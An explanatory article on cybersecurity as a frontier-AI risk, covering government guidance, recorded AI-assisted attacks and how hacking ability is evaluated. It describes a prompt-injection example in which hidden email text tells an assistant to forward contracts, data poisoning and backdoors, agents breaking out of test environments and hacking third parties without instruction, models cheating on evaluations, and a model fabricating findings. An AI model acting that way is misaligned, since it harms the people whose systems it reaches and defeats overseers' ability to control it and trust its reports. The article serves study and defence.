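# Cybersecurity as a core risk in frontier AI safety and government guidance

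## What cyber risk from AI means and who writes the guidance

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who would enter, steal or damage them without permission. Artificial intelligence (AI) became central to the field once general-purpose models, which write text and code on request, could do a useful share of an attacker's work. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Governments and the companies that build frontier models rank cyberattacks among the gravest dangers these models pose, alongside chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Agencies in Britain, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere now publish guidance, most of it voluntary but some backed by law.

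The phrase "cyber risk from AI" covers three risks. The first is cyber misuse, in which a person uses a model to carry out or improve a cyberattack. The second is that a person attacks or steals an AI system, and protection against this is called the security of AI. The third is uninstructed action, in which an AI agent breaks into a computer although nobody told it to. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions with little human direction. Preventing one of these risks does not guarantee preventing the others. For example, a company may protect its model from theft but still rent it to a criminal.

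### How an ordinary intrusion goes

Suppose a firm's staff log in from home through a remote-access server. An attacker looking for a way in first tries to find out which of the firm's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, who works at the firm, and whether any staff passwords have leaked from other sites. The server has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For example, the login page might skip the password check when it receives a malformed request.

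An attacker who finds a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or cause damage. Writing one takes skill, and people who test frontier models pay close attention to whether a model can do it.

The exploit gives the attacker access to one machine, but seldom the most valuable one, so the attacker tries to spread. The first machine may store passwords that also work on other machines, or it may hold an administrator's account. How far the attacker gets depends heavily on how the firm has set up access. If the firm follows least privilege, giving each person, program or agent only the access required for its task, a clerk's stolen password opens the clerk's files and little else. Otherwise, the attacker may reach the customer database and the backups, copy the data, and perhaps encrypt everything and demand a ransom.

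The software's maker can issue a patch, a correction that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can study it to work out what it fixes, so customers who delay may be at greater risk than before its release. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. No patch exists for it, so even customers who install every patch promptly must rely on other defences. Zero-days attract publicity, but many intrusions use only a valid password.

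### Attacker's tool, target, or source of the intrusion

In February 2026, a low-skill attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the audit office of the US Congress. The attacker reportedly got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, where the owners had chosen weak passwords and had not switched on multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The attack used no new technique, but the AI services seem to have helped the attacker reach more targets. How much that matters depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. GAO took the case from industry reporting, and it is unclear from this one case what the same person would have managed without AI. In GAO's other, more elaborate example, from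 June 2026, attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways past them.

An AI system can itself be the target of an attack. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the output is good. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. An attacker who cannot reach the weights may still be able to tamper with the training data so that the model learns something harmful or wrong, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. This is called data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a finished model reads, so that the model follows them.

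Suppose an AI assistant can read a manager's email and send replies. A stranger could email the manager and add an instruction in white type at the foot of the message, telling the assistant to forward the last ten contracts to an outside address. The model receives the manager's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish which instructions to follow. The stranger would not need to steal a password, because the assistant already has access. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, listed such agent hijacking among the risks when it asked industry for advice in January 2026, along with data poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off).

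When an AI agent acts without instruction, there is no attacker behind the action. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was not training or testing an agent at the time. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga places the break-in among roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By his count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

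In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gave this kind of event an official name and definition. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defined the task or maintained human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a third party's computer, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and agents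 that move physical machinery without permission.

Prompt injection falls outside the definition. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent attack somebody, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. Mitiga's co-founder calls this a blind spot, and he has a point from the victim's side, since the damage is the same either way. But the cause matters for preventing the next intrusion. Developers can address prompt injection by keeping hostile text away from the agent and limiting what such text can trigger, whereas an uninstructed action requires them to re-examine the training, the task instructions and the isolation of the test environment.

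Official texts do not always classify these events the same way. NIST is considering a two-part revision of its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would therefore include both a criminal using a chatbot and an agent straying from its task, although the two cases have little in common except that the AI system is not the victim.

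### The agencies and their powers

Most of the bodies that write about AI and cybersecurity can advise or test. Very few can make an AI developer do anything.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, writes the security guidance. Since 2016 it has advised businesses, public bodies and individuals and helped them recover from attacks. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the NCSC as the country's technical authority for cyber threats. In that role, the NCSC gives warnings, threat assessments and technical support to the regulators that enforce security rules for essential services.

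The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. It started work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed on 14 February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release, gives developers its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards, and works with the NCSC on cyber threats, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI cannot block a release. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that it is not a regulator and that the developer decides whether to release a model. Testing was still voluntary in August 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the arrangement but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By then, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had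 taken unauthorised actions without being instructed to during AISI's cyber tests, though AISI identified no real-world harm.

The American work is spread across more agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies and the operators of services such as water and power. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a vulnerability, but it cannot order an AI developer to do so. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects the government's classified systems. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it also evaluates new AI models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models within a voluntary scheme, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

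The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods, guidelines and standards but is not a regulator. Its centre for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" as part of the centre's mandate, which makes it partly an advocate for the industry whose models it tests.

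The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models and enforces their obligations under the EU AI Act. The Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines.

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It has no authority over companies, but the five countries' cyber agencies often write and publish guidance jointly, so companies in all five countries get the same advice. Other organisations sometimes join them. CISA and the NCSC issued joint guidelines on secure AI development in 2023 under the names of 23 cybersecurity organisations.

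### Which documents bind anyone

| Kind of document | Who has to follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Nobody; they are advice | The 2023 joint guidelines of CISA and the NCSC |
| Code of practice | Nobody has to sign, but signing can be a way to show compliance with a law | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security |
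| Executive order | US federal agencies | Executive Order 14409 |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope, on pain of penalties | The EU AI Act |

In the United States, an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set up a voluntary scheme for companies, but it cannot impose new duties on private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. The next president can revoke the order.

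Voluntary documents can also gain legal weight over time. The October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA are expressly voluntary, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will become the standard for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment with President Trump on controls and audits for frontier models. A signatory that breaks this commitment could face a claim for deceptive practices, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Both are forecasts by practising lawyers about what courts and regulators may do.

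### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On the day of the joint commitment, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, whose full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, adopts the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so for now the new term means the same as the old one. The change is confusing because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. NIST's guidance on "SI agents", for example, is about AI agents of the kind companies already run.

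Earlier regulations, orders and contracts can keep their wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can enact one, as Arnold & Porter notes. GAO, which works for Congress and so is not covered by the executive-branch order, still wrote "AI" in its November assessment. Some federal agencies were also still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The CAISSI page lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 under the centre's other abbreviation, CAISI.

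## Why governments rank cyberattacks among the gravest AI risks

Most cyberattacks cost money or expose private data, and few kill anyone, so it is not obvious that they belong beside biological weapons on a list of the gravest dangers from AI. Governments and researchers who put them there rely on five main arguments:

- Skill in programming is also skill in attack, so models become more dangerous as they become more useful.
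- Copies of a program can repeat an attack cheaply.
- A model can give unskilled people abilities they lacked.
- Essential services run on the same flawed software as everybody else.
- Hacking ability makes other dangers more likely, because people or AI agents can use it to steal model weights or to leave a test environment.

Real attacks so far best support the argument that AI lets attackers repeat an attack many times with little effort. There is much less evidence that AI-assisted attacks have severely damaged essential services.

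### AI-assisted attacks on record

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

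Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in and deciding which data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding a way in and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

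Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the part of the campaign that used Claude.

GAO found in its November 2026 assessment that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. The assessment drew on literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, and it describes both the February password attack and the June malware-testing case. The June case resembled laboratory work more than an intrusion. Besides testing malware, the agents searched security research for new attack methods and reported their results. GAO's summary does not give the number of victims in either case.

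The group that Anthropic caught had to build its own software for coordinating the agents. Attackers have since been able to download a similar program, ARTEX, which is for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own network to find its weaknesses. ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands that AI agents carry out, and it can use models from many companies. The developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

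On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Security experts pointed out in IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) that this was the speed of the fastest cases, not an average.

CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about this class of programs, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. MeriTalk reported that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA did not say how many incidents there were or name the federal agencies.

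In the campaigns with published figures, attackers tried to breach many more organisations than they are known to have breached. The two ARTEX entries in this table come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

| Campaign | Targets | Known breaches | Who counted the breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful | Anthropic |
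| ARTEX attack on customers of the software supplier ConnectWise, October 2026 | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | Huntress, a security company |
| ARTEX espionage by the Chinese group Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine | CrowdStrike, a security company |

Criminals have used ARTEX too. An attack on South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

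### How much difference AI has made

It is clear that attackers use AI. It is much harder to tell how many of these attacks would have happened anyway.

The broadest statement of the scientific consensus is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 100 experts. The experts found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, but they could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection or something unrelated, and incident reports rarely show which.

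On the theft of data and passwords, one industry source in the review recorded an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks and a 23% increase in attempts to steal login details. But the experts judged that AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other factors, though they added that some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the increase in phishing, in which an attacker tricks people with false messages.

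One part of the review is now out of date. In February 2026 nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish, and the experts said this was because agents tended to lose track of long tasks and get stuck on simple errors. In April AISI found that two models could complete simulated network intrusions without human help, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no attacker directing them. It is still hard to establish cause and effect. For example, CISA's alert shows that attackers used these frameworks against American agencies, but not what those attackers would have done without them.

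### Skill in programming is also skill in attack

A model that can find and correct a mistake in a large program has much of what it needs to find a vulnerability and write an exploit. Developers are competing to make models better at programming because customers pay for it, so models are likely to get better at cyberattacks even if no developer wants them to. In November 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

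Much of the evidence that AI can find software vulnerabilities comes from defensive work. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Attackers can find flaws in the same way, then exploit them instead of fixing them.

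This overlap makes the risk hard to remove. A developer can train a model to refuse every request about hacking, but security staff would then lose a tool they need. Some developers instead limit certain products to vetted organisations. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block that help.

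An attacker can use a working exploit the day they get it, whereas turning good advice on making a pathogen into a biological weapon still requires equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work.

One objection is that skill in tests carries over imperfectly to real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Tests in which a model reads a program's source code are also weak evidence of how well it would attack targets whose code it cannot see. The contest results date from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the objection is weaker than it was.

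A better objection is that an attacker with a valid password, as in GAO's February case, doesn't need programming skill. Better exploit-writing matters most when writing the exploit is the hard part of the attack, as with zero-days.

### Copies make attacks cheap to repeat

An attacker who has one agent that can carry out an intrusion can run hundreds of copies for the price of the computing time. The expected number of successful intrusions is a simple product:

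successful intrusions = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate

In this invented example, each attacker has $10,000 a year to spend, and the cost of an attempt falls from $200 to $20.

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Successful intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 1% | 50 |
| Cost of an attempt falls tenfold | 100 | 500 | 1% | 500 |
| Defenders also halve the success rate | 100 | 500 | 0.5% | 250 |
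| Low cost also doubles the number of attackers | 200 | 500 | 0.5% | 500 |

In the last row, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.05%, a twentieth of its original level, to get back to 50 intrusions. The figures in the table don't assume that the model is better than a human hacker.

The calculation leaves out some things that would slow the growth. Attackers may keep the savings instead of making more attempts. They probably choose the most profitable targets first, so extra intrusions would be worth less to them. People may also have to do some of the work that follows an intrusion, such as negotiating a ransom.

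Some real figures point the same way. GAO cites an academic study in which generative AI cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%, which is a larger fall than the one in the example. In the ConnectWise campaign the attackers are known to have entered only about 7% of the environments they tried, and that still came to at least 162. (These attempts all exploited one supplier, so they were not independent of each other as the formula assumes.)

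When attempts take little effort, attackers can also pursue less valuable targets. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents can now closely examine even a small organisation's forgotten websites and old software, he argues, so obscurity no longer protects it.

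The main counterargument comes from CISA's alert, which says that agentic offensive frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but do not change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. If so, defences that worked before should still work, and an organisation that has fixed its known vulnerabilities is at less risk from many attempts than an unpatched one is from a few. For now, the frameworks also sacrifice stealth for speed, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing them.

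This is a good reason to doubt that AI has made existing defences useless, but a weaker one for ranking the risk lower, because many organisations have never put those defences in place. They may have avoided attack so far only because no skilled attacker had time to target them.

### Attackers with little skill

In June 2024, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said that AI could take a beginner to an intermediate level (FedScoop, *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'*, 2024). By November 2026, the FBI was warning that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Powerful states already employ skilled hackers, so the larger worry is that AI will enable the many people who would like to attack somebody but until now could not.

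The evidence for this is mixed. A well-resourced, professional group ran the 2025 espionage campaign, so it is weak evidence of what beginners could do. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on that scale. It had some grounds, since the group relied mostly on openly available security tools and had developed little beyond the software that connected them to Claude. ARTEX, released eight months later, made that kind of connecting software available to anyone.

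However, the low-skill attackers seem to have done best against poorly protected victims. The South Korean financial institutions lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, according to the FBI, and so did the devices in GAO's February case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication. The cases support the claim that AI lets low-skill attackers find and exploit many poorly protected victims, but it has not yet clearly let them defeat strong defences.

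Developers can hinder beginners by refusing their requests and closing their accounts. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts as it identified them over ten days. But an attacker can switch to another model. Chinese models, particularly a family from DeepSeek, were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI analysed. These models are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused requests presented as penetration testing. An attacker can also download a model with openly available weights and run it where no developer can see its activity.

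### Essential services share the same flawed software

Power companies, hospitals and banks buy much of their software from the same suppliers as other firms. A single vulnerability can therefore expose thousands of organisations, including some that provide essential services. The ConnectWise campaign worked through one supplier of IT management software, whose customers include companies that run computer systems for others.

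In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), experts convened by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, compared the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. The experts consider the stakes higher now because the United States relies far more on digital systems and AI capabilities are spreading faster. Operators are also building AI into health care, energy, transport and finance, which adds new systems to attack.

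Governments compare cyberattacks with weapons mainly because an attack that shuts down a region's electricity or hospitals may kill people, and a government cannot compensate the dead. Theft of customer records does limited harm to each victim.

This argument also has the least support from observed AI-assisted attacks. In the campaigns described above, the reported harm was stolen data and unauthorised access. CISA said the organisations attacked included operators of critical infrastructure, but the published accounts of its alert do not mention a loss of power or water. Governments are ranking this risk by what an attack could do, as they do for biological weapons.

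Shared software has an advantage for defenders, since one patch can protect every customer that installs it. But the FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that organisations overlook, such as supplier portals and old services still running in the background, and these are often patched last.

### Stolen models and agents that leave their test environment

Hacking ability can also increase risks that governments list separately. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank's network can also help a spy break into an AI company's network and copy its model weights.

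A stolen model adds less danger if attackers can already download one that is nearly as good. Models that developers consider too dangerous to release may still be far more capable than any that are freely available.

The connection with loss of control is more direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with people unable to regain it except at extreme cost, if at all. Such a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to stop it, and being able to break into computers would help with all three. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked companies. A UN-backed scientific panel raised the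 possibility of loss of control in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

Escaping human control permanently would take much more than breaking out of a test. A system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against its operators and an environment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The risk gives even people who think ordinary cybercrime is manageable a reason to want developers to measure an agent's hacking ability before giving it access to important systems.

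### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

All five arguments would be much weaker if AI helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders use the same models, which can scan their source code for vulnerabilities, search network traffic for signs of an intruder and sort through far more alerts than their staff could read.

Expert opinion on whether AI favours attackers or defenders has varied. At the June 2024 event where Kaiser spoke, federal security officials still believed that AI gave defenders a decided advantage. A year later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders could gain more than attackers because they control the environment and can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. But this would require AI to do defensive tasks reliably, and defenders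 to keep up with faster discovery of vulnerabilities. In September 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) warned that without government intervention, advanced AI could give attackers a decisive advantage.

Some researchers reject the idea of a single balance between cyber offence and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, then examines how AI might change each one. It finds that AI strengthens some, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged, and concludes that the field has too many parts for one answer.

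The National Academies' experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term but think it could favour defenders later. They reason that attackers already have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything, and that AI speeds up attackers' work more than defenders'. An attacker can use AI to find a vulnerability and write an exploit faster, and loses little if an attempt fails. A defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, coordinate several teams and install it on machines that people are using.

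Much of the delay therefore has organisational causes that a better model would not fix by itself. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew a similar conclusion in a draft briefing based partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security. The hardest gaps it found were approval chains that require a human signature, purchasing rules that prevent organisations from adopting a new defence within a few weeks, and response teams that expect one incident at a time.

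The long-term case for defenders is that they can see their own systems from the inside, which attackers find hard to copy. AI could therefore check those systems continuously and repair flaws as it finds them. It could also make formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, practical for more software. Paul England, one of the experts in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), called the short-term outlook concerning and the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic". He thinks the main task is to shorten the time between the two. Limiting access to the best models may slow attackers down, but the experts doubt that such limits can last as capable models spread around the world.

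In a strong objection to the optimists, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that well-equipped companies may be able to verify all their software, but most organisations are "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow existing best practice. AI could give defenders the advantage on average and still leave these organisations worse off, because their attackers get the new tools and they do not.

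Defenders also face difficulties with their own AI tools. GAO's experts mentioned cost, a shortage of AI skills, trouble fitting the tools into existing systems, and new weaknesses that generative AI introduces. An attacker can try again when a tool fails, but operators in critical sectors need to know that a tool is reliable, because a false alarm may stop an essential service. There is no standard way to assure a tool's quality.

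Both GAO and the National Academies found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks. Until there is one, governments will find it hard to tell whether the balance between offense and defense is shifting, or in which direction.

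## How a model's hacking ability is measured

Evaluators have no agreed standard, so they use several kinds of test, from written questions to attacks on a simulated company network. The tests differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack. Developers and governments use the scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Written questions and puzzles

The quickest method is to give a model hundreds of written questions on subjects such as network protocols and common programming mistakes, and have a program mark the answers. The score is the percentage the model gets right. AISI used question sets for months in its early testing. A high score shows that a model knows a lot about hacking, but not that it can hack, which takes a long series of correct actions and recovery from mistakes.

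A capture-the-flag puzzle tests whether a model can break into a small system. The evaluator builds the system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The model gets access to the system and some hacking tools, and it scores only if it finds the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty in the institute's suite of 96 tasks. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks need about one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

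In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 10% of the time. Two years later they succeeded about half the time, and one model had completed an expert-level task, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a live competition in March 2025 in which AI agents competed against people, with 8,129 human teams registered. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, but only in the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge.

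Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation and is guaranteed to contain a weakness, whereas someone attacking a real company cannot be sure there is one to find.

A model may also solve an old puzzle by reproducing a solution published online instead of working one out, because AI companies train models on text from the internet. Cybench's 40 puzzles come from four competitions that were recent in 2024, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Newer models may well have trained on the answers, and outsiders can rarely check whether they did. Secret tests, such as the US government's classified benchmark, reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check the tests themselves.

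A model with internet access can also look for the answer during the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes cheating has not inflated its published results, but acknowledges that its automated monitor may miss cases.

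### Flaws in real software

Other tests use vulnerabilities from real programs. The five in this table, all from Epoch AI's review, differ in how much help the model gets and what counts as success.

| Test | What the model gets | What scores |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Crashing the flawed version of the program but not the patched one |
| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 vulnerabilities, with standard protections off | Running code of the attacker's choice on the target |
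| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 vulnerabilities in a browser component, with standard protections on | Each of 16 steps towards running such code |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications, with no description of the flaw and no source code | Any one of eight kinds of break-in, such as reading private files |
| SCONE-Bench | The code of 405 financial programs on the Ethereum network that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | A working exploit |

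In CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the model receives a description of the vulnerability, so a high score shows skill at exploiting vulnerabilities but is little evidence of skill at finding them. Success in ExploitGym also overstates what would work on a well-configured computer, because the evaluators turned off standard protections in their tests.

The highest possible score on a test can be well below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities let an attacker run code at all, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score.

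Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if any of 16 attempts works, whereas AISI averages over single attempts, so their results are not directly comparable. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The 16-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can fail without consequence. The single-attempt figure is more useful if a failed attempt would set off an alarm.

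A model sometimes finds a flaw that the evaluators did not know about. Fortune (2026) reported that in an OpenAI test with 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack. The model is unlikely to have memorised those two flaws.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the agent has to steal data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 machines. It starts with access to the network, and has to steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The score is the number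 of steps the agent completes.

These ranges came closer to real intrusions than any puzzle, but until late 2026 AISI's published results came from networks with no security staff defending them. An agent was not penalized for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one. Stealth may be one of the harder skills for models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% success on network attack tasks but only 52% on evading detection, barely above the 51% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

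An agent may also work out that the network is a simulation. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment and inferred who was operating it. A model that suspects a test might hold back, which would make its score too low, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In July, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* reported mixed evidence on whether the agents believed the situation was fictional.

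### People with and without a model

None of these tests measures uplift directly. To do that, researchers have to give people attack tasks with and without a model and compare the results.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested whether a model helped novices and experts carry out attacks. Each person first attempted a challenge using only the open internet, then a new challenge using both the internet and a model. There was no statistically significant difference in how quickly people completed each phase of the attack (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as significant). Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

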